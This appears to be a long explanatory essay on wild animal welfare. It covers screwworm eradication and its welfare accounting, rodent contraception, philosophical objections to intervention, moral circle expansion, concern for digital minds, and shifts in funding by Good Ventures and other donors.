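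No gene drive for the screwworm is ready to use yet. The United States is testing a genetically modified fly in outdoor cages in Panama, but a modified fly doesn't necessarily carry a gene drive. Polansek and Schlitz (2026) call the testing a milestone in *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest*. Moreno and the co-author are more than 90% confident that full eradication is very unlikely in the next few decades unless there is a gene drive, steady American support and cooperation from almost every South American country.

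Screwworm Free Future has so far worked mostly on coordination. It set a first-year budget of $305,471, hired Seunik in September 2025 and talks to officials and scientists in several countries. When the US Department of Agriculture announced a $100 million research fund, the group offered applicants free help with their proposals, according to *The USDA is investing USD100M in innovation for screwworm* (Screwworm Free Future, 2026). The department has since chosen 40 projects.

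Ranchers' losses make this kind of lobbying possible, since few politicians would spend money on the welfare of wild deer alone. A 2005 estimate put the savings from eradication in Latin America at $3.5 billion a year. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped invent gene drives, would welcome eradication but says in *Potentially actionable opportunity* that the decision belongs to South Americans, and that outsiders will not help by lecturing them about a moral duty.

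### The welfare account of eradication

Screwworm Free Future estimates that it could spare about 100 animals an excruciating death for each dollar donated, but says the figure has "extreme uncertainty". The calculation starts from a guess that South America has about 89 billion wild mammals, which could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that 0.1% to 4% of them catch screwworm each year, or 89 million to 3.6 billion infections, and that a campaign costing a few million dollars would bring eradication forward by several years.

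There is very little evidence for the infection rate. One reader of the group's launch post passed on a biologist's complaint that the rate relied on a study of feral pigs. Another source is a 1937 paper that found screwworm in 12 of 298 wild rabbits in North America. Most South American mammals are small rodents and bats, which spend much of their time in burrows and caves and may rarely catch screwworm. The reader thought the true number of infected animals might be closer to a million than a billion. If that number is a thousandth of what the group assumed, a dollar spares a tenth of an animal instead of 100.

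The estimate also leaves out most of the other effects of eradication.

| Effect | In the estimate? | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Animals spared an infection | Yes | Shrinks the benefit if small mammals rarely catch screwworm |
| The survivors' later deaths | Roughly | Cuts the benefit if many go on to starve or die slowly |
| The survivors' extra life | No | Adds to the benefit if that life is good, subtracts if it is bad |
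| Changes in population | No | Could go either way, depending on which species grow or shrink |
| Flies never born | No | A loss if their lives would have been good, a gain if bad |
| Growth of livestock farming | No, except as a reason for governments to pay | More cattle and cleared forest, with effects on very many animals |

A deer that escapes screwworm will eventually die of something else, so the calculation compares screwworm with predation, disease and other causes of death. A quick death from a predator is probably much better than a week of being eaten by larvae. The deer's extra years are harder to value. It may live several more years and breed, so anyone who thinks most wild lives are bad has to weigh those years, and the lives of its fawns, against the pain it escaped. If food is short, the extra deer may also starve or cause others to starve. The biologist expected the change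 in populations to help on balance, because parasites turn the flesh of large, slow-breeding animals into huge numbers of small, fast-breeding ones.

A movement that counts insects' suffering also has to count any happiness screwworm larvae have, even if they are disgusting and few people would keep a parasite alive for its pleasure. A clutch of 300 larvae that feed for six days adds up to about five years of larval life. Suppose a fatal infection is as bad for a deer as losing half a year of healthy life. The larvae's lives would then have to be about a tenth as good, day for day, as a healthy deer's to cancel the benefit of sparing the deer. If ten clutches feed on the same deer, a hundredth is enough.

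The effect on livestock farming may matter more than any of this. Cattle would suffer less, but cheaper ranching would probably mean more cattle and faster clearing of the Amazon. The same reader was about 90% sure that the expansion of ranching would be bad overall, and about 90% sure that this harm would be smaller than the benefit to animals spared infection, but could imagine fires set to clear forest killing more animals than eradication saved. Wild Animal Initiative planned to fund research on the welfare effects of eradication, and Seunik's group lists the ecological effects as a research priority. Until there are results, the figure of 100 animals per dollar is best read as an estimate of one benefit.

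### Rodent fertility control and other near-term options

Contraceptive bait would lower rat and mouse numbers by preventing births, replacing the cruel poisons that cities and farmers often use. These poisons, called anticoagulants, stop the body from recycling the vitamin K it needs for blood to clot. A poisoned rat bleeds internally and takes days to die, and an owl or fox that eats it swallows the poison too.

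Such contraceptives work in the laboratory, but pilots have not shown that they work in the field. For the bait to work, wild rats have to keep eating it even when there is plenty of other food in the rubbish. Rats from the next block can also move into empty burrows, and more of the remaining young may survive when there is less competition for food. If a city puts out bait, clears rubbish and sets traps at the same time, it cannot tell whether the bait caused a decline unless it compares the area with similar places that had no bait. Supporters have proposed a research prize, which would pay only for results and so leave the risk of failure with the researchers.

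Screwworm eradication would probably increase the number of its hosts, while fertility control is meant to reduce the number of rodents. If most of these animals' lives are bad, the change in numbers counts in favour of contraception and against eradication, and if most are good, the reverse is true. Someone unsure whether these lives are good overall therefore cannot assume that both projects are good just because both prevent painful deaths. Contraception has the advantage of being easier to stop, because a city can stop putting out bait, whereas nobody can easily recall a gene drive.

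Other proposals have similar problems. Rethink Priorities' *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals*, published in March 2026, assessed measures that might be ready within a decade. Researchers had 20 hours for each new assessment, which took about 30 hours including reviews. They scored each measure on criteria including the number of animals affected, the risk to other animals, the prospects for outside funding and the value for building the movement. No option did well under every reasonable set of values.

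Contraceptives for city pigeons are likely to appeal to the public and could win allies for the movement, but according to the assessment, a meaningful share of wildlife contraception projects could lower welfare. In rice fields, artificial sex pheromones can stop stem-borer moths from finding mates. Their use in Indonesia was associated with 40–56% fewer pesticide applications, though this intervention will matter less to people who doubt that moths can feel anything. Replacing blocked culverts would let fish swim upstream, where many would eat other fish and their eggs, and the researcher who studied this could not tell whether reconnecting rivers helps fish on average. Another contributor changed their mind drastically in the last few hours of a 25-hour assessment.

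The database scores many risks but not the risk of preventing or shortening good lives, so it may overrate measures that reduce populations. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and suspects that its researchers were too optimistic about how much these projects would help build the movement.

The Center for Wild Animal Welfare, launched in Britain in late 2025, works on policy, an area where the movement had done little. Such work seems difficult even when politicians are willing. According to the database, city councils could probably be persuaded to consider wild animals in their planning, but it was unclear whether such a promise would help the animals much, and it might even set the cause back.

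### Should people intervene at all?

Long before anyone proposed these projects, critics used predation to attack animal ethics as a whole. They argued that if animals' suffering gave people a duty to help, people would have to protect zebras from lions. They considered this absurd and concluded that there is no such duty. Horta replies that predation is bad for the zebra, and that nobody thinks it absurd to rescue a human from a lion. The duty applies only where helping does more good than harm, and removing lions today might leave far more zebras to starve. In *Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen likewise defends a duty to intervene but does not think people should start by removing predators.

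This answers the practical worry, but a critic can still ask what would follow if people could end predation safely. Horta would then accept that they should, which the critic finds absurd. The screwworm example makes that conclusion easier to accept. Like predators, screwworm larvae must eat other animals to survive, yet hardly anyone objected when the United States eradicated the species within its borders.

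People who value species and ecosystems for their own sake may object more strongly in South America. Moreno and the co-author distinguish removing an invader from deliberately driving a native insect to extinction. The fly is food for other animals there and pollinates some plants, though probably not many. Uruguayan researchers expect no ecological harm from eradication on their grasslands, but Moreno and the co-author found no review of its effects in tropical Central America. Such research could show whether other species need the screwworm, but not whether the species has value in itself. Horta and the philosopher Catia Faria, who wrote *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, would say that a species feels nothing, so nothing can be good or bad for it, and only individual animals can be harmed.

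Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object for the animals' own sake, arguing in *Zoopolis* (2011) that wild animals form something like sovereign nations and are entitled to run their own lives. They accept help from outsiders, but not help that takes over. Horta answers that sovereignty deserves respect when a community can look after its members, and that a population in which almost all the young soon die is more like a failed state. That comparison fits frogs, which may lay thousands of eggs, better than deer, which have only a few young. But the autonomy argument gives little reason to leave a deer with screwworm, since an animal free of larvae is better able to run its own life. It counts more against contraception, which takes away an animal's ability to breed, although a city that stops using contraceptives may go back to poisoning rodents.

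Clare Palmer ties duties of care to relationships, so she holds that people may generally leave wild animals alone but owe help to those they have made vulnerable. Faria, like Horta, rejects the claim that people may generally leave wild animals alone. The two views may lead to the same conclusion about the screwworm. Moreno and a co-author argue that cattle farming made the fly more harmful to wild animals by giving it a vast and steady supply of hosts. If they are right, people helped cause the problem, and Palmer's view could support a duty to address it.

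Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves grant that suffering is a reason to act, but argue in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018) that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict whether a large intervention would reduce suffering or increase it. They ask for models that can predict the effects on animals' welfare as well as on ecosystems. Faria and Johannsen see uncertainty as a reason for research, and Johannsen supports research on gene drives in particular. The two sides disagree about how much evidence an intervention needs, but they are closer than the paper's title suggests, and Delon later worked on Rethink Priorities' database. No one has found ecological side effects from the North American screwworm eradication, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the animals there are better off.

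### Habitat loss and the animals in the soil

If most wild lives are bad, destroying habitat might reduce suffering. Tomasik has argued that beef from cleared rainforest does more good than harm because clearing the forest leaves fewer wild insects. The biologist who criticised the screwworm estimate disagreed, arguing that stable forests have more specialised animals that breed slowly, while disturbed land favours generalists that have many young and lose most of them. Clearing a forest might therefore leave fewer animals but a larger share with short, painful lives.

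The organisations have good reasons to avoid recommending habitat destruction. The case for it depends on a judgement about net welfare that nobody can yet support with measurements, and a mistake would be very hard to reverse. Recommending it would also alienate the ecologists and conservationists whose help they need. Rethink Priorities considered the risk of serious damage to the movement's reputation when it chose which measures to study. These reasons do not refute Tomasik's argument, and anyone confident that most wild lives are bad still has to explain why habitat loss is not good.

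Vasco Grilo, the EA Forum writer who presses Wild Animal Initiative about soil animals, makes a related point about every project in this section. Anything that changes how people use land also changes how many mites, springtails and nematodes live in the soil. These animals are so numerous that, even if each counts for very little, the effect on them could exceed the benefit to the deer or rats a project is meant to help. Nobody knows whether soil animals' lives are good or bad, so nobody can say whether that effect is good.

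Hecht answers that limited projects can go ahead while the field gradually learns to count such effects. This is reasonable for a trial of rodent bait, which a city can end if the results look bad. It is less reassuring for screwworm eradication, because ranching might spread across much more land before anyone knows how to count the animals living beneath it.

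## Moral circle expansion and concern for digital minds

Some members of the movement think their work will matter most to beings that do not exist yet. Tomasik wrote in 2009 that the suffering in nature today, though tragic, is small compared with what humans with far more advanced technology could cause or prevent. They might make other planets habitable (terraforming), send probes to seed lifeless worlds with biological material, or run computer simulations so detailed that the animals in them could suffer.

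Tomasik (2015) saw the simulations as an extension of the computer models of natural selection that researchers already run. With enough AI added, the simulated creatures might feel pain when they were injured or killed. Tomasik therefore wanted advocates to spread concern for wild animals before anyone had such powers. He suggested starting with philosophers, animal activists, transhumanists and scientists, because other people might find the idea so absurd that they stopped caring even about the animals they eat. He thought the public might be more receptive to a warning against spreading wild animal suffering to space, since heeding it wouldn't require people to change their daily lives.

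### The case for a wider moral circle

The Sentience Institute, a think tank founded in 2017, turned this into a more general strategy called moral circle expansion, which means widening the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis compared the strategy with work on AI alignment, which aims to make a very capable AI behave as its designers want, and tentatively preferred moral circle expansion.

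An aligned AI could still serve people who don't care about small or unfamiliar minds. A civilisation that survived and spread through space might then use vast numbers of such minds for labour, experiments or entertainment. Anthis's example is a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. He guessed that the far future would be close to neutral on average, with a significant chance of being very bad, which would make ensuring humanity's survival less valuable than most effective altruists assume.

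If the best possible future is worth +1, the worst −1 and extinction 0, preventing extinction can gain at most 1, while changing a civilisation's values could gain up to 2. Anthis gave this argument little weight, because a factor of two is small in such comparisons and because an unaligned AI might create suffering beings instead of killing everyone. He relied more on the neglect of moral circle expansion. In 2018 he knew of only one effective altruism group explicitly committed to it, his own, while several worked on alignment. That count leaves out ordinary animal charities, and the top ones had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than one estimate of all alignment spending that year. Anthis also conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and called this the best argument against his view.

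Many people would rather make AI safe first and leave questions of value to wiser descendants. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, says humanity should protect its potential and then think very hard about how to use it, and that he was not proposing to put animals on other planets. Anthis had already objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so it is valuable only if people will probably choose well, which is the point in dispute. Future people might also lose the chance to change course, if designers fix an AI's values permanently or if colonists travel too far and too fast for later moral ideas to reach them.

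Gregory Lewis, who had promised the Sentience Institute $1,000 if Anthis published the argument, was not persuaded. He argued that designers with narrow sympathies might still build an AI that learns better values than theirs, and that selfishness, a technical mistake or an arms race might lead to disaster even if the designers had wide sympathies. Lewis added that if the designers' attitudes are what matters, advocates should try to change those attitudes directly instead of campaigning against factory farms. Anthis expected direct outreach to provoke a backlash and doubted that AI researchers' views would move far from those of the society around them.

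Lewis is right that a wide moral circle would not be enough. Whether it is needed depends on how an AI gets its values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI should satisfy human preferences, so animals would count only as far as humans care about them. Public attitudes to animals would then matter a great deal. Another design might have the AI work out what people would value after long reflection. Anthis doubts that reflection reliably widens the moral circle, because the values people reach may depend on the values they start with.

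The AI researcher Paul Christiano rejects the whole strategy in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He argues that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible, partly because people with different values can waste their efforts cancelling each other out. Tomasik had once defended spreading values with a simple calculation. If the value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the share of people who hold your values, you should work on whichever factor you can raise by the larger percentage. He thought a well-funded group would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of people who support a rare view by 1% or even 10%. Partly because of Christiano's reply, Tomasik later decided that this argument gave too little weight to compromise.

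Anthis answers that moral circle expansion isn't a contest of this kind, because he never meets anyone who says they like to keep their moral circle small. He may be right about people who have never thought about insects, but his answer is less convincing where a wider circle would cost someone money, as it would for a cattle rancher or a company that profits from digital workers.

A reader asked Anthis why, if neglect and numbers matter so much, he did not put wild animals ahead of farmed ones. Anthis replied that the worst futures would probably look more like farms, where the powerful use the weak, than like forests. He also thought advocating for digital minds was better than advocating for wild animals in almost every respect. Tomasik largely agrees about farms, and expects a brief period of terraforming followed by a much longer digital future.

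Wild animals still matter to the strategy because some future suffering may be unintended. If people start a simulation and leave it running, they may excuse the suffering inside it as natural, much as they now excuse suffering in a forest. Horta and Rozas (2024) give wild animals a more central role in *Animals and Longtermism*, arguing that longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, should consider all sentient beings. They also argue that indifference to animals could worsen how people use them and help spread wild animal suffering.

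### Insects, digital minds and small probabilities

The case for moral concern about digital minds, meaning possible sentient beings that run on computers, is much like the case for concern about insects. If sentience is what matters, then neither species nor substrate, the material a mind is made of, matters in itself. A being that might be sentient deserves some moral weight. Because there may be so many of these beings, even a little weight for each can add up to a great deal.

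Suppose a company runs a trillion simple programs, each with a 1% chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient programs is ten billion, more than the number of people alive. But if the programs share a design, probably either all of them are sentient or none are. If so, there is a 99% chance that none are sentient and a 1% chance that all trillion are, with no chance of a number near ten billion. The calculation also doesn't account for how much each program feels or whether its life is good or bad.

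Many people object that tiny probabilities should not govern decisions. Under expected-value reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance that 10^21 beings are sentient amounts to a trillion expected sentient beings, which would outweigh all of humanity, and anyone could win an argument by assuming a larger population.

Defenders can reply that 1% is not tiny, since people insure their homes against less likely losses. They can also ask where the cut-off should be, because people who ignore every risk below one in a million may ignore a million separate risks that together are quite likely to cause harm. A more modest reply is that expected numbers justify research and precautions that take few resources, but not giving up everything else. This seems the most reasonable of the three, though it leaves unclear how many resources a precaution may take.

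The objection is stronger against campaigns for future digital minds than against research on insects. Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of sentience, there is a 10% chance that such beings will ever exist in large numbers and a one-in-a-million chance that a campaign today changes how people treat them. The campaign then has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping any sentient being. These numbers are also invented, but advocates for insects have one fewer probability to estimate because insects already exist.

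In other ways digital minds are an easier case than wild animals. People design them, so a developer could try to avoid features that might allow suffering, and a government could regulate what developers build and how many copies they run. Digital minds also don't need an ecosystem. A deer saved from screwworm may starve or eat another deer's food, but sparing a program pain has no such effect unless the program is part of a simulated ecosystem. The objection that nature is too complex to improve therefore mostly doesn't apply to digital minds. Clare Palmer's objection about relationships mostly doesn't apply either, because whoever creates a vulnerable being has a relationship with it.

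Sentience may be harder to judge in digital minds than in animals. An insect has nerves and shares part of its evolutionary history with us, whereas an AI trained on human writing could describe pain fluently without feeling any.

### Does concern for animals carry over to AI?

Moral circle expansion works best if concern for one neglected group leads to concern for others. Anthis and Paez offer some historical support for such a link in *Moral circle expansion* (2021). William Wilberforce and George Thorndike Angell, for instance, opposed slavery and also helped found early societies against cruelty to animals. But a third factor, such as growing wealth or a compassionate temperament, might explain both concerns.

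Concern may also fail to change behaviour. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed around 5–6% since 1999. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people will treat AI the same way, recognising its sentience but withholding moral concern. They might also make the opposite mistake and care about systems that feel nothing. None of this evidence shows whether someone who comes to care about insects is then more likely to care about AI.

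The two fields share people and institutions. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, has written about the moral claims of animals and AI systems. Rethink Priorities has studied invertebrates and digital sentience. The Sentience Institute's founders considered focusing on digital minds from the start, but doubted that a new charity could make much progress on such an unfamiliar subject. Zach Groff, who worked with Ng to correct Ng's model, is now working on digital minds at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

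### Good Ventures leaves, and partly returns

Both fields were also affected by one foundation's decision. In 2024 Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would leave a few smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, including wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects. It would also not enter new areas by default, which ruled out research on the moral status of digital minds that Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. The overall budget for farmed animals did not change. Wild Animal Initiative lost about half its funding, and Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on wild animals and invertebrates.

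Dustin Moskovitz, who runs the foundation with Cari Tuna, explained the decision in an exchange on the EA Forum. He said each unusual area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He felt responsible for what grantees did, and did not think having an independent body distribute the money would change that, because critics would still blame him. People locally had blamed him and Tuna when a group they had funded for unrelated work later supported a controversial San Francisco prosecutor, even though Moskovitz had not voted for the prosecutor.

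Moskovitz was not convinced that money spent on insects would do more good than money spent on chickens, cows or pigs. He said he could be persuaded, but would rather someone who felt strongly about the subject took it over. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He said he did include digital minds in his circle of moral concern. When readers summed up his reasons as public relations, he objected that this was only one of the drawbacks he meant, and withdrew an earlier comment that had encouraged that interpretation.

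Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure had also lost access to the foundation's money, was the most persistent critic. He doubted that research on digital minds would damage anyone's reputation, and said that a movement had "pretty seriously lost its path" if it ignored whether the minds it aimed to control had moral value. He also thought that effective altruism's willingness to follow strange arguments had attracted many of its most talented people and some of its other large donors. Another commenter pointed out that work on stunning shrimp before slaughter, now among the most promising projects for animals, got money only because earlier funders had tolerated odd ideas. The same commenter thought Wild Animal Initiative had become too normal to harm anyone's reputation.

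Not everyone sided with the critics. One reader, whose friends thought it bizarre to spend money on the welfare of future AI even though they were highly educated, could easily imagine a hostile article about it. Others thought a foundation should support only what its owners believe in, and that these fields would be healthier with donors who believed in them. That is a good argument for having many funders, but it did little to help groups that had to find new ones within a year or two.

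On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported that Good Ventures would again consider its recommendations on digital minds, along with some areas of AI policy and research on the long-term future. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates, and nothing since suggests that Good Ventures is considering those areas again. Coefficient Giving could in principle recommend wild animal projects to its other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from them that year, over twice as much as the year before.

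Digital minds now seem to have better funding prospects than wild animals. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, posted in July 2026 by Groff (zdgroff, 2026), invited proposals on the possible sentience, moral status and legal position of AI systems. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes the Astera Institute's plan to spend more than $600 million over ten years studying how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. Most of that money will fund neuroscience rather than work on AI welfare, but the research could help judge which animals and machines are sentient. Work on wild animals has received smaller sums. One grant in the Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* round pays for a programme lead whose tasks include finding low-risk ways to help them.

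### What advanced AI could do for wild animals

AI may also change the lives of wild animals directly. Wild Animal Initiative's strategy director is especially worried that if AI surpassed the most capable human thinkers, faster technical progress would let people take animals into space. Nobody knows how to make sure that animals on another planet would have good lives. Hecht, the charity's science director, is more worried about Mars than Venus because settlers on Mars would probably live on the ground. On Venus, temperatures are mild only high in the atmosphere, so people would need something like a space station, which would have less room for animals.

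The strategy director worries about spreading life that people don't yet understand. Tomasik similarly urges future settlers to stop and look for more compassionate alternatives before they create new ecosystems. The director does not assume that most wild lives are bad, however, and would not press a button that painlessly removed all wild animals.

AI could also help wild animals by speeding up research. It can already search hours of video for a behaviour that a person would need weeks to find. Better drones, tags and microphones might let researchers follow much smaller animals, and perhaps even record their breathing or heart rate. Better models might predict how a change in one species affects others. But the charity's staff have so far found no outstanding example of AI predicting the results of a wildlife management decision.

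The strategy director thinks a large academic field will be somewhat less valuable if AI surpasses human researchers within about 20 years, but still worth having. Five hundred scientists with ten AI assistants each could do more than 50 scientists with ten each. Researchers in a respected field could also persuade officials to use AI to benefit animals. They might have to settle disagreements sooner than expected, because conservationists, hunters and animal rights advocates can all support basic research but would oppose many of the interventions that research might make possible.

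Fieldwork is likely to speed up least. People still have to catch a bird, take its blood and test whether a hormone or a call reflects how it feels, and until cheap and skilful robots can do this, faster analysis will not remove the delay. An AI trained on today's data would also have almost no information about the welfare of the most numerous animals. The strategy director therefore suggests leaving some of the modelling to future AI and doing more of the slow work now, especially measuring animals' bodies and validating indicators of their welfare.
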